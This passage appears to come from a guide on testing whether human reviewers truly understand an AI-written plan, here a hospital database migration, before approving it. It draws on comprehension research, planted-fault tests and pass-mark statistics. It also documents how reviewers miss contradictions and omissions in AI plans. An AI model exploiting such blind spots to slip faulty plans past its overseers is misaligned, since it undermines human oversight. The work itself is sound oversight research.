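(The paper doesn't give d′. The values in the last column come from combining the detection rates with the rates at which students reported contradictions in the same two sentences of sound texts, which were 15% for short texts and 19% for long ones.)

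In the hardest condition, 29 of 47 students missed a contradiction between two neighbouring sentences that they had been told to look for. Of those 29, 24 rated themselves as having understood the text well, as did 16 of the 18 who found the contradiction. A supervisor who asked these students whether they had understood would have learned almost nothing about who had noticed it.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until they get an error signal, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a statement that doesn't fit, rather than making the effort to keep measuring their comprehension. If this is right, "I didn't see any problems" means only that the reviewer got no such signal. Glenberg and colleagues add that people may be worst at detecting their own ignorance in subjects that are new to them.

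The effect of the wording fits the idea of a failed match. "This stability" refers to something the reader should already have read about, so the reader looks for it and finds fluctuations instead. A new conclusion doesn't refer to anything earlier, so the reader adds it to what came before.

Singer, Solar and Spear (2017) point out in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information* that readers may also overlook errors in information that a sentence takes for granted. Taking information for granted is another way of presenting it as known, so testers don't have a simple rule for which planted errors are easy to notice. They should therefore plant errors in the style in which the AI normally writes its plans, and try different wordings before assuming that one is easier than another.

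Adding two paragraphs to the text raised the miss rate from 11% to 36% for one wording and from 32% to 62% for the other. For plans, this is the more worrying result, because an AI's plan can run to many pages and its conflicting steps are rarely next to each other.

The conflict in the hospital plan is also less direct than the ones in these texts, because no step states when the copying back ends. Before their main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues had tried an indirect contradiction in a 1,600-word text about perception, whose last key passage conflicted with something readers could only infer. In the second of two unpublished studies with that text, nobody found the contradiction, and 95% were confident that they had understood the passage. Those readers hadn't been told to look for contradictions, though, so having to infer may not have been the only difficulty.

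The misses in the main experiment were spread across many students rather than concentrated in a few careless ones. Among those who read the longer texts, 18 had no confident misses, 23 had one and 6 had two. Chance would produce almost exactly this distribution if every student were equally likely to make such a miss. With only two contradictions per person this is a weak check, but it is a reason not to judge a reviewer on a single anomaly item.

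### Losing half of a contradiction

To notice a contradiction, a reader has to have both statements in mind and compare them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* examines which of these steps fails when children miss a contradiction. The 12-year-olds who missed one but could recall the information had apparently not compared the statements. Adults can fail at the earlier step of having both statements in mind.

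In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later recall what they had read. Many missed the contradictions. Those who missed them often recalled only one of the two statements, neither, or both with an explanation that removed the conflict.

Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results with the construction-integration model, in which well-connected items strengthen one another and poorly connected ones drop out. Readers normally give extra weight to statements that are important to the text as a whole, but the simulated readers who missed contradictions gave them too much. The statement that fitted their overall interpretation received so much support that the contradicting statement dropped out, leaving no conflict to detect. Their comprehension was otherwise normal. The simulation shows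 that this excess weighting can produce the observed errors, though other mechanisms might produce them too.

A reviewer of the altered hospital plan could go wrong in the same way. After five steps, they expect the hospital to keep its old database up to date all weekend in case the new one fails. The deletion on Sunday doesn't fit that expectation. When a colleague asks about the plan later, the reviewer says that the hospital deletes the old database "at the end, on Monday". Another reviewer remembers the Sunday deletion but explains it away by deciding that the copying back probably finishes early, or that the AI must mean that staff delete the old database's user accounts.

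The first of these reviewers has a sensible overall interpretation that matches the original plan but not the one the hospital is about to carry out. A good working model may not be enough to catch errors, because a strong model can also lead a reader to discard the statement that conflicts with it.

The recall test is an easy way to tell these failures apart. After the decision, the reviewer puts the plan away and writes down when each step happens. A reviewer who writes "delete on Monday" has not retained the altered statement. One who writes both "delete on Sunday" and "copy back until Monday" has retained both statements and either didn't compare them or found a way to reconcile them.

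### What each anomaly requires of the reviewer

Anomalies differ in what the reviewer has to bring to them, so a score that lumps them together is hard to interpret.

| Change to the hospital plan | Kind of anomaly | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion moves to Sunday at 06:00 | Contradiction between steps | Steps 4, 5 and 6 together |
| The check in step 3 disappears | Omission | An expectation that the plan should include a check |
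| A check of record counts is supposed to catch altered doses | Conflict with knowledge | The fact that a record with a wrong dose still counts as one |
| Entries stop at 21:00 instead of 22:00 | None (harmless control) | Memory of the original plan |

The contradiction is the only anomaly that a reviewer can find in the text alone. A careful reader could find it with some arithmetic, without knowing why anyone would want to go back to the old database. The tester should therefore ask reviewers who find it what would go wrong. "The times don't match" and "From Sunday morning the wards have nothing to return to if the new system fails" are both correct objections, but only the second shows that the reviewer has a working model.

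An omission is harder to notice because it leaves nothing in the text for other statements to clash with, so the reviewer has to expect the missing step. That expectation can come from a working model in which a copy can fail and the wards depend on it, or from a rule such as "every copy needs a check". Either kind of reviewer will ask for the missing step, but only the one with the model can explain what the check would have to compare. The tester has to renumber the remaining steps, because a jump from 2 to 4 would reveal the omission.

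The conflict with knowledge also affects the original plan, because its step 3 only compares record counts, and a count can't detect a wrong dose. A reviewer who rejects the original for this reason has understood it better than one who approves it, but will lose a mark if the tester has classified the original as sound.

Before planting errors, the tester needs a version of the plan that competent people agree is sound. Step 3 could become "Compare every copied record with its original, and keep the wards on paper until all of them match." This also covers what staff should do about a mismatch, which the original leaves open. The original step 3 can then serve as the planted error. The tester should also have several specialists check the corrected version for other faults, because AI-written plans can contain unintended mistakes.

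The change from 22:00 to 21:00 makes the wards rely on paper for nine hours instead of eight, but the rest of the plan works as before. A reviewer who has never seen the original has no reason to object. One who has seen it may ask, "Didn't this start at ten?", which is evidence of good memory. If a reviewer says the plan won't work because of the change, the tester should count this as a false alarm, but only after checking with a ward manager that 21:00 is harmless, since it might fall in the middle of the evening medication round.

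This control is most useful when an AI revises a plan after a first review. A reviewer can find changes in the second version by comparing it with what they remember of the first, and the tester needs to know how much of the reviewer's success comes from this comparison.

### Finding faults by remembering the original

An experiment with programmers suggests it could be a large part. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted faults in code that people had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI chatbot and code they had never seen.

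The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each solved one small programming task alone and another with the chatbot, and read the description of a third without solving it. They didn't know a comprehension test would follow. The experimenter then altered the code so that it still ran but behaved wrongly, for example by adding one to a number, reversing a condition or turning a plus into a minus. Each of the two programs a participant had produced contained four faults, and the unseen one contained five, so that people couldn't just search until they reached a familiar number.

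| | Written alone | Written with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Share of finds that people put down to remembering the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People did worst on unseen code by every measure. They took the longest, missed the most faults and marked the most sound code as faulty, so the difference can't be due only to greater caution about marking code as faulty. Unseen code is also the closest match to an AI's plan, which the reviewer usually sees for the first time when asked to approve it.

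The comparison between the first two columns is harder to interpret, because people said they had found most of the faults in the code they wrote alone by remembering what had been there before. Their higher score on that code may not mean that they understood it better. Excluding the finds they attributed to memory, they found roughly 36% of the faults in the code they had written alone and 53% of those in the code they had written with AI, which reverses the order of the two scores.

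That calculation shows only that the totals can't separate understanding from memory, not that people understood the AI-assisted code better. Someone who remembers that a line contained a plus can find the fault without reasoning about it, but might well have found it by reasoning too. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have measured the ability to recall the code, but they point out that people who rated their own understanding higher also found faults faster. This reply isn't very strong, because people who remember a program well are likely to feel that they understand it.

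A tester can reduce this problem by giving each reviewer only one version of a plan, as Schmalhofer and Glavanov did with their LISP sentences. If the reviewer has to approve a revision, the harmless change to 21:00 can serve as a control. A reviewer who objects to the Sunday deletion and also asks about 21:00 may have found both changes by comparing the two versions from memory. A reviewer who objects to the deletion but accepts 21:00 without comment is more likely to have reasoned about the plan. The tester can also ask reviewers how they found each fault, as Oertel and colleagues did, although they may not always know.

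### Questioning an AI's plan before approving it

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in actual AI plans. Their 214 online participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks, each together with the draft that resulted from the plan. The language model GPT-4o had produced all of the material. Two of the plans were sound and three contained one error each:

- A plan for a report on user reviews of an app instructed the AI to emphasise the positive comments, although many of the reviews were negative.
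- A plan for a summary of a council meeting left out the follow-up actions, which the task had explicitly asked for.
- A plan for a short news summary included irrelevant steps.

The researchers tested whether questions about a plan would make people less willing to accept a faulty one. One group got assumption prompts, in which they picked a step and chose or wrote down what the AI must have assumed. Another got what-if prompts, in which they chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and the draft, and the researchers checked whether their feedback identified the planted error.

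People given assumption prompts accepted faulty output least often and people given what-if prompts accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompts, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question helps or harms. The statistical test also treated each person's verdicts on the three faulty plans as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

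The figures for accuracy, which count correct verdicts on sound and faulty plans together, are confusing. In the main results, the group with assumption prompts was the most accurate and the group with what-if prompts the least. The appendix reports a second analysis, a mixed-effects model that allows for differences between people and between tasks, and its order is the exact reverse:

| Prompts | Adjusted accuracy in the appendix |
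|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Both | 42% |
| None | 52% |
| What-if | 58% |

The adjustment could have changed the order, but a coding error seems more likely. In the main results people were less accurate on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, and in the appendix this is reversed as well. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent and interpret the low figure for assumption prompts as a reduction in mistakes. Coding wrong verdicts as 1 and right ones as 0 would explain all of this. The adjusted accuracies would then be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order as the main results. Only the original data could confirm this, so for now the adjusted figures don't support a conclusion in either direction.

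This experiment tested whether thinking about what-if questions changes people's decisions. It didn't test whether people who answer them well are better at finding errors, so it also doesn't show that such questions are poor tests of comprehension. The prompts had no right or wrong answers, and nobody scored the responses. People chose the step themselves and could write "No impact".

The assumption prompts may have helped participants by hinting at an error, apart from any benefit of considering assumptions. For the faulty step in the plan about user reviews, one answer option was that highlighting positives "maintains team confidence and that is most important", which comes close to stating the flaw. Participants saw this option only if they chose to examine that step, but on average they examined more than one step. Prompts about existing steps offer less help with an omission, because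 no prompt can be attached to a missing step.

Every error in a plan also appeared in the draft report, so people could find it by noticing that the report sounded too cheerful. In a separate study, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people, 5 of whom concentrated on the draft first. Someone who reviews the hospital plan has no draft to look at, and the old database may be gone by the time the results are visible.

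### Why a test needs sound plans as well as faulty ones

If a test contains only faulty plans, a reviewer who rejects every plan gets full marks. The tester also needs to include sound plans to find out whether the reviewer can tell them from faulty ones.

Take three reviewers who each judge ten faulty plans and ten sound ones. Here d′ treats the rejection of a faulty plan as a hit and the rejection of a sound plan as a false alarm:

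| Reviewer | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.1 |
| Ben | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| Carla | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.3 |

Anna and Ben caught the same number of faulty plans. But Ben was just as likely to reject a sound plan as a faulty one, so his decisions contain no information about which plans were faulty. Carla caught fewer than either of them but has the highest d′, because she almost never rejected a sound plan.

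Carla still may not be the best choice for the hospital, because d′ doesn't measure how readily a reviewer rejects plans. If a missed fault could destroy medication records and an unnecessary rejection leads to only a few hours of rework, the hospital might prefer Anna. It could also ask Carla to reject plans when in doubt, which would raise both of her rates, but no such instruction would help Ben.

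The harm from wrong judgments also depends on how common faulty plans are. Half of the plans in this test are faulty, but suppose that in ordinary work only 10 in 100 are. If Anna behaves as she did in the test, she will reject 8 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 sound ones, so more than four out of five of her rejections will be unnecessary. She may not keep rejecting plans at this rate, because reviewers who find that most of their objections are mistaken could well start to approve more readily. A test in which half the plans are faulty won't reveal that change.

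Twenty plans are also too few to measure d′ precisely. With ten of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for Anna's d′ runs from roughly −0.1 to 2.3, so even the difference between Anna and Ben could be due to chance. Reviewers could instead mark each step as sound or faulty, as the programmers did with their code, so that a 20-step plan yields 20 judgments. These judgments aren't independent, since a reviewer who misunderstands the copying back may misjudge several steps at once, but they show where the reviewer sees a problem.

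If the hospital has only one plan to test with, a reviewer who judges both a sound and a faulty version of it will discover the change by comparing them. The tester can instead give the sound version to some reviewers and the faulty one to others, and calculate d′ for the group. This shows whether people like these can detect the fault, but not whether a particular reviewer can.

Testers should also record the reasons for each rejection, because a reviewer who rejects the plan with the Sunday deletion because they dislike paper records has made the right decision without noticing the fault. It is better to calculate d′ from the decisions alone and to report separately how many of the planted faults the reviewer identified and could explain. Counting only rejections with a correct reason as hits, while still counting every rejection of a sound plan as a false alarm, makes reviewers look worse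 than they are. If Ben had given the right reason for only 3 of his 8 correct rejections, his d′ would fall from 0 to about −1.4, as if he had accepted faulty plans more often than sound ones.

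## Whether different question types measure different abilities

Writing recall, inference, what-if, transfer and anomaly questions takes a lot of work. If reviewers who do well on one kind nearly always do well on the others, the hospital could ask twenty recall questions instead, since those are the easiest to write and mark. Researchers who study reading tests have argued since the 1940s about whether different question types measure different abilities, and much of their evidence favours the simpler test.

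### One reading ability or several

Most of this evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between people's answers to many questions. If inference takes an ability that recall doesn't, people's answers to inference questions should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers to recall questions.

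Muijselaar, Swart and colleagues (2017), in *The Dimensions of Reading Comprehension in Dutch Children*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 996 fourth-graders to 77 questions about nine texts. They classed 33 questions as literal (recall questions), 29 as inferential and 15 as evaluative, which meant that a child had to bring in background knowledge or reading strategies. Their model had one general factor for all the questions and smaller factors for each text and each type of question:

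| Factor | Share of the variation in answers | Reliability (0 = pure noise, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18.7% | 0.94 |
| Literal | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| Inferential | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| Evaluative | 1.4% | 0.13 |

A separate score for inference is almost entirely noise once the general factor is removed. The children found the inferential questions harder. Muijselaar and colleagues conclude that both types of question depend on the same ability and that inferential questions demand more of it.

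They cite three early studies, by Davis, Spearritt and Thorndike, that also found only one reliable factor. *An Analysis of the Dimensionality of TOEFL Reading Comprehension Items* reports a similar result for a widely used test of English as a foreign language, whose "reasoning" questions did not form a second factor. Even questions based on Kintsch's levels can all reflect a single component. In *Effects of Interactivity on Recall of Health Information*, four questions about the textbase and two about the situation model did so, although two questions are hardly enough to reveal a second component.

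The best evidence that question types measure different abilities comes from adults. Tschense and Wallot (2022), in *Modeling items for text comprehension assessment using confirmatory factor analysis*, had 383 people read one of three short stories, summarise it and answer questions about it. A model with separate factors for single statements, main ideas and inferences fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, for every story and for both open and yes/no questions. The scores for statements and inferences correlated at only 0.24 on the open questions and 0.10 on the yes/no questions.

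Both results depend partly on how the researchers or test publishers chose the questions. Publishers usually drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest of a test, which makes the test more reliable but can remove questions that measure something else. Muijselaar and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for their result. Tschense and Wallot instead discarded questions until those of the same type correlated with each other and those of different types hardly did, and then found that the types were distinct. The correlations between types were only slightly higher before this selection, which supports their finding. But some of their final scores are based on as few as three questions, which can make them unreliable, and unreliable scores correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing.

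A tester who has asked only a few questions of each type should therefore be very reluctant to tell a reviewer that their recall is strong and their inference weak. It's also often unclear which type a question belongs to. The two researchers who sorted the questions for the Dutch study initially agreed on only 73% of them.

### What a correlation says about one reviewer

Factor analysis explains differences between people, but before an approval the hospital needs to know what one person understands about one plan. Even a strong correlation between scores on different question types doesn't establish that.

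Suppose recall and inference scores correlate at 0.8 and both follow a normal distribution. Of the reviewers whose recall is one standard deviation above average, about one in eleven will be below average on inference.

A correlation also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If three reviewers get 80%, 90% and 100% on recall and 10%, 20% and 30% on inference, the correlation is perfect, even though none of them understands the plan. A whole group can recall well and infer poorly, as Perrig and Kintsch's readers did when they could recall the description of a town but couldn't infer its layout.

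Together, all the factors in the Dutch model explain about 42% of the variation in the answers. The rest is specific to individual questions. Some of it is luck, but some presumably depends on whether a child had understood the particular point being tested. Similarly, a reviewer with excellent reading comprehension can miss the one point that makes a plan dangerous.

The children also differed in basic skills that affect every type of question. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with vocabulary and 0.42 with how fast they read single words. A hospital's reviewers are probably all fluent readers, so differences in these skills would contribute less to the correlation between their scores on different question types.

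Experiments are better suited to the question. If a change in how people read or work affects one type of question and not another, the two types must measure at least partly different things, however closely the scores correlate across people. McNamara's group found such a difference when it varied a text's coherence. A recent experiment found one when it varied whether the person or an AI agent wrote a program.

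### What users of a coding agent knew about their code

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board. The researchers randomly assigned some students to work with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that questions would follow.

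The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, three of each type, and saw only the snippets that the questions contained:

| What the user had to do | Agent | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names of elements and functions in their code | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.035 |
| Recognise their own code next to an equivalent version | 0.593 | 0.960 | < 0.001 |
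| Identify the purpose of a piece of code | 0.630 | 0.860 | 0.004 |
| Predict what a change to the code would do | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.916 |

The largest gap is in the second row, where guessing would give 0.5. The two versions did the same thing and differed only in how they were written, so this question tests verbatim memory. People can be expected to recognise code they typed themselves, and a reviewer can understand a plan without remembering its wording. The programmers in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues also relied heavily on memory to find faults in code they had written alone. The 23-point gap for purpose is more worrying, because someone who approves a plan should know what its steps are for.

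The users seem to have had some idea of how much they understood. Their ratings correlated with their comprehension scores, unlike the ratings in the contradiction experiment by Glenberg and colleagues. Part of the correlation may exist only because the agent users knew they hadn't written the code.

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Both groups now had only the chatbot. The agent users scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

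Balepur and colleagues used a mediation analysis to examine why the groups came out so close. This method divides the effect of one thing on another into the parts that pass through particular intermediate steps. Here, the agent could affect the extension through the quality of the code that people started with, through their comprehension of it, or in some other way. With scores from 0 to 1, the parts add up as follows:

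$$\underbrace{0.177}_{\text{better starting code}} - \underbrace{0.204}_{\text{weaker comprehension}} + \underbrace{0.065}_{\text{any other route}} = 0.038$$

The agent users had a better game to build on but understood it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The first two parts differ reliably from zero, but the third part and the total don't. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from −0.163 to 0.239, so the agent could have considerably helped or harmed the extension.

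This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the study randomized who got the agent but not who understood their code. More capable students may both understand code better and extend it better. The researchers adjusted for scores on a background quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't fully measure a student's ability. They also combined all the comprehension questions into one score, so the analysis doesn't show whether purpose questions are better than recall questions at predicting who can extend code.

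### Why the groups did equally well on changes

The last row of the table matters most for what-if questions. To explain that result, Balepur and colleagues suggest that the change questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent may still learn how their website behaves without learning its code.

Both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong, and the chatbot users found these questions the hardest of the four types. So the questions weren't too easy, if "too easy" means that almost everyone answered correctly.

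People could also have worked out the answers from the code in the question. One question, for example, showed the function that draws the board and asked what would happen if its loop left out the last row. The correct answer was that the program would no longer access the bottom row. Anyone who can read a loop could have answered this without having seen the game before. But the purpose questions contained code too, and the agent users did much worse on those.

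The wording may explain the difference. The change question described the function as one "which renders the game board", nearly answering the purpose question about the same function. It therefore gave the agent users the knowledge they seem to have lacked, and they only had to reason from it. What-if questions about a plan can reveal the purpose of a step in the same way.

The other explanation, that agent users understood the game's behaviour, is plausible because more of them had a working game and could click on squares and watch the board change. But someone who understands this behaviour should also be able to identify the function that draws the board, so this explanation doesn't account for their low scores on questions about purpose.

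The equal scores are also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the agent users' true score on change questions could be anywhere from 18 points below the chatbot users' to 16 points above it. The agent's effect on recognising code was clearly larger than its effect on predicting changes. The contrast between purpose and change questions is at the edge of statistical significance, so it may be partly due to chance.

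Even so, the results don't fit a single ranking of question types with recall as the least demanding. The usual ranking comes from Bloom's taxonomy, which orders learning from knowledge of facts up to harder skills such as analysis. *An investigation of the construct validity of a taxonomy of reading comprehension* tested 415 students with 74 questions from the first four levels, and the average difficulty appeared to rise with each level. The chatbot users roughly followed this order, doing best at recognising their code and worst at predicting changes, while the agent users showed the reverse pattern.

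A reviewer may therefore answer what-if questions well without knowing what is in the plan. Someone who reads "the copying back fails at noon on Saturday" in a question can work out the consequences even if they had forgotten that the plan included copying back. For this reason, it is worth keeping recall questions about the few facts the plan's safety depends on.

### Predicting a system and catching its mistakes

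*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict what a system will do also notice when it does something wrong. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model.

In the first experiment, some people could see the model's formula and others couldn't, and the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. For each apartment in the test, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the formula with two facts guessed the model's predictions most accurately.

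The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

How well people corrected the model's mistakes seems to have depended on whether they could see its formula. The number of facts seemed to make little difference, even though people who saw the formula with eight facts were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. The results therefore don't show that being able to predict the model made people less critical.

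The later experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, but it largely disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's details distracted people from the apartment. They also suggest that in the first two experiments, people's guesses about the model's prediction may have pulled their estimates towards it.

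Reviewers could make the same kind of mistake with the hospital plan. Suppose the hospital schedules the move for the weekend in March when the clocks go forward. Forty-eight hours after 06:00 on Saturday is then 07:00 on Monday, an hour after the hospital deletes the old database. A reviewer who can trace every record through the plan may never think to check the calendar, and only an anomaly item would reveal that oversight.

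The participants were members of the public who estimated prices, and a plan gives a reviewer much more to check than a single number. But the experiments are good evidence that people who predict a system well won't necessarily catch its errors.

### What people can answer without reading

Prior knowledge is the main rival explanation for good scores on inference questions. An engineer who has moved a dozen databases might score well without having read the plan.

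Even a published reading test can contain many questions that people can answer without reading the passage. Keenan and Betjemann (2006) gave people the questions from the Gray Oral Reading Test without the passages. They answered 56 of the 65 questions more accurately than chance, and about 16 of them correctly more than 75% of the time. People's accuracy on a question without the passage predicted accuracy with the passage better than measures of reading skill did. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the questions that didn't require the passage, so those questions were of little use for identifying the disability.

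The test's publisher, PAR, says that the fifth edition's questions have been completely revised and that their open-ended format ensures they depend on the passages. This format stops people from picking the most sensible option, but they can still answer from what they already know. For example, the engineer could use background knowledge to explain why a hospital would keep its old database up to date.

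To find out how much knowledge can achieve alone, a tester needs a no-reading baseline, which is the score of comparable people who answer the questions without having read the text. *PoTeC*, a German collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading textbook passages, includes such a baseline. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions about six biology and six physics texts to 35 people who hadn't read them:

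| Group | Biology questions | Physics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates | 35% | 21% |
| Physics graduates | 32% | 19% |
| People with neither degree | 30% | 21% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. A degree in the subject helped very little, and people who had read the texts did significantly better. On the physics questions every group scored below 25%, perhaps because some wrong options sounded more plausible than the right one. A tester should therefore compare readers' scores with the measured scores of non-readers instead of assuming that non-readers will score at chance.

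A low baseline shows that people couldn't answer the questions well from prior knowledge alone, but knowledge can still contribute to readers' scores. Among people who had read the texts, graduates in the relevant subject generally did better than others, even on questions that nobody could answer well without reading. Their knowledge helped them understand the text, as it should when readers build a situation model.

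A correct answer is much weaker evidence that a reviewer has a working model of the plan when most people who haven't read the plan can also answer correctly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a reviewer has such a model, that 90% of reviewers with one can answer a certain question, and that reviewers without one do about as well as people who haven't read the plan. If 80% of non-readers get the question right, a correct answer raises the tester's estimate only from 50% to 53%. If 20% do, the estimate rises to 82%.

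The comparison group needs as much background knowledge as the reviewer. If ward managers provide the baseline, a question that any database engineer could answer from experience will seem to require the plan. It also helps to measure that knowledge in the reviewer, as *PoTeC* did with separate background questions for each text.

A no-reading baseline could also help explain the equal scores on change questions in the coding experiment. Balepur and colleagues report a small check of this kind for their recall questions. Two students answered 12 of them without seeing the code and got 38% right, where guessing would give 50%. The same check on the change questions, with the snippets included, would be more informative. If programmers who had never seen the games scored around 75%, the questions probably measured general skill in web programming, which the two groups had in similar amounts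 at the start.

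## Building and scoring a comprehension test for one AI plan

A hospital that has to approve its database move by Friday needs about ten questions on the points that matter most to the approval, and a scoring method that doesn't hide a dangerous misunderstanding. It doesn't have time to try out dozens of questions on hundreds of readers.

### Choosing the links and writing the questions

The plan's dependency graph has eight arrows, but some matter much more than others. Few reviewers would make a bad decision because they had forgotten that the new database needs a copy of the records before the wards can use it. A link is critical if a reviewer who misunderstands it could approve a plan that harms a patient or loses records for good. By that standard, the hospital plan has four critical links:

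- Steps 1 and 4: Friday night's doses are only on paper until somebody types them in.
- Steps 3 and 4: Matching counts don't rule out wrong doses, and the plan has no instructions for a mismatch.
- Steps 4 and 5: The wards can return to the old database without losing entries only because the hospital copies new entries into it.
- Steps 5 and 6: From Monday at 06:00 there is nothing to return to.

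The ten questions below cover all four. The last column gives the likely answer of a reader who has only a textbase.

| | Question | Type | Steps | Correct answer | Answer from a textbase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would you approve this plan as it stands? What, if anything, has to change? | Anomaly | All | Names a real fault, such as the missing instructions for a mismatch | "Yes. It copies, checks and then switches." |
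| 2 | What happens on Monday at 06:00? | Recall | 6 | The hospital deletes the old database | The same |
| 3 | What do staff compare before the wards switch? | Recall | 3 | The number of records in each database | The same |
| 4 | Why does the hospital copy new entries back to the old database? | Inference | 4, 5, 6 | So that the wards can return to it until Monday | "To keep both databases up to date." |
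| 5 | At 06:15 on Saturday, the new screen shows no midnight dose for a patient. What can the nurse conclude? | Inference | 1, 4 | Very little, because the dose may still be only on paper | "Nobody gave it. The wards use the new database now." |
| 6 | At noon on Sunday, which databases contain a dose that a nurse recorded at 11:00? | Inference | 4, 5 | Both | "The new one, because the wards have switched." |
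| 7 | The record counts match. Could the new database still show a wrong dose? | Inference | 2, 3 | Yes, because a record with a wrong dose still counts as one | "No. Staff have checked the copy." |
| 8 | Step 2 silently skips every record with a missing date of birth. What happens next? | What-if | 2, 3, 4 | The counts differ, but the switch may go ahead because the plan has no instructions for this | "The check finds the problem and staff fix it." |
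| 9 | The copying back fails at noon on Saturday and nobody notices. The wards return to the old database on Sunday at 15:00. What is missing? | What-if | 4, 5 | The last 27 hours of entries, which are still in the new database if anyone can read it | "Nothing. The copying back lasts 48 hours." |
| 10 | A second site uses the same old database and can't stop entries on Friday night. What goes wrong? | Transfer | 1, 2, 6 | Entries that miss the copy exist only in the old database, which the hospital deletes on Monday | "The second site has to use paper as well." |

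A reader with only a textbase would get about two of the ten questions right. The order of the questions keeps later ones from giving away earlier answers, as long as the reviewer can't go back. Question 7, for example, includes the counts tested in question 3.

Question 1 uses faults the plan already has. This is safer than planting an error in a plan people are about to carry out, since somebody might follow the altered version by mistake. The reviewer gets the mark for naming a real fault, whether or not they would approve the plan. If they name a fault that isn't in the answer key, the tester should ask a specialist before marking it wrong.

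Before using the questions, the tester should give them to a colleague who has the plan but not the answer key. If the colleague has a good reason for a different answer, either the question or the plan is ambiguous.

Several people with the reviewer's background should also answer the questions without seeing the plan, as a rough baseline. If four out of five answer a question correctly, it is a bad question because it clearly doesn't require the plan. If all five get it wrong, that doesn't prove the question is good, because the share of such people who would answer correctly could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

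Any database engineer could answer question 7 without reading the plan, but it's still worth asking because a reviewer who answers that matching counts guarantee correct doses isn't ready to approve this plan.

### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose the hospital gives each question four options and requires 7 correct answers out of 10. If a person has the same chance $p$ of getting each question right, and the answers don't affect each other, their chance of passing is:

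$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

The table compares three pass marks:

| Person | Chance of getting a question right | Passes with 7 | Passes with 8 | Passes with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25% | 0.35% | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| Expert who hasn't read the plan | 60% | 38% | 17% | 5% |
| Reader with a fairly good working model | 80% | 88% | 68% | 38% |
| Reader with a very good working model | 90% | 99% | 93% | 74% |

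With a pass mark of 7, more than a third of experts who haven't read the plan still pass, although almost everyone who guesses at random fails. The pass rate among experts matters more, because reviewers of AI plans are more likely to be busy experts than random guessers.

A pass mark of 9 would fail most of these experts, but also 62% of the readers with a fairly good model. It is better to replace the questions that experts can answer from experience, because readers of the plan can still do as well as before. If the experts' score without reading falls from 60% to 30%, only about 1% of them will get 7 right.

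Real questions differ in difficulty, so these figures are approximate. An expert who always got the same six of the ten questions right would also score 60%, but would never pass.

Ten questions also measure a person's overall understanding very imprecisely. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose testing whether a person or an AI understands a subject with questions drawn at random from all those somebody might ask about it. If a person averages 90% on ten such questions, the tester can be 95% confident only that their average on all possible questions is above about 55%. With 100 questions, that limit rises to 81%.

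### Why the total isn't enough

Suppose two reviewers, Dana and Erik, each get seven questions right:

| | Recall (2) | Inference (4) | What-if (2) | Transfer (1) | Anomaly (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Erik | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

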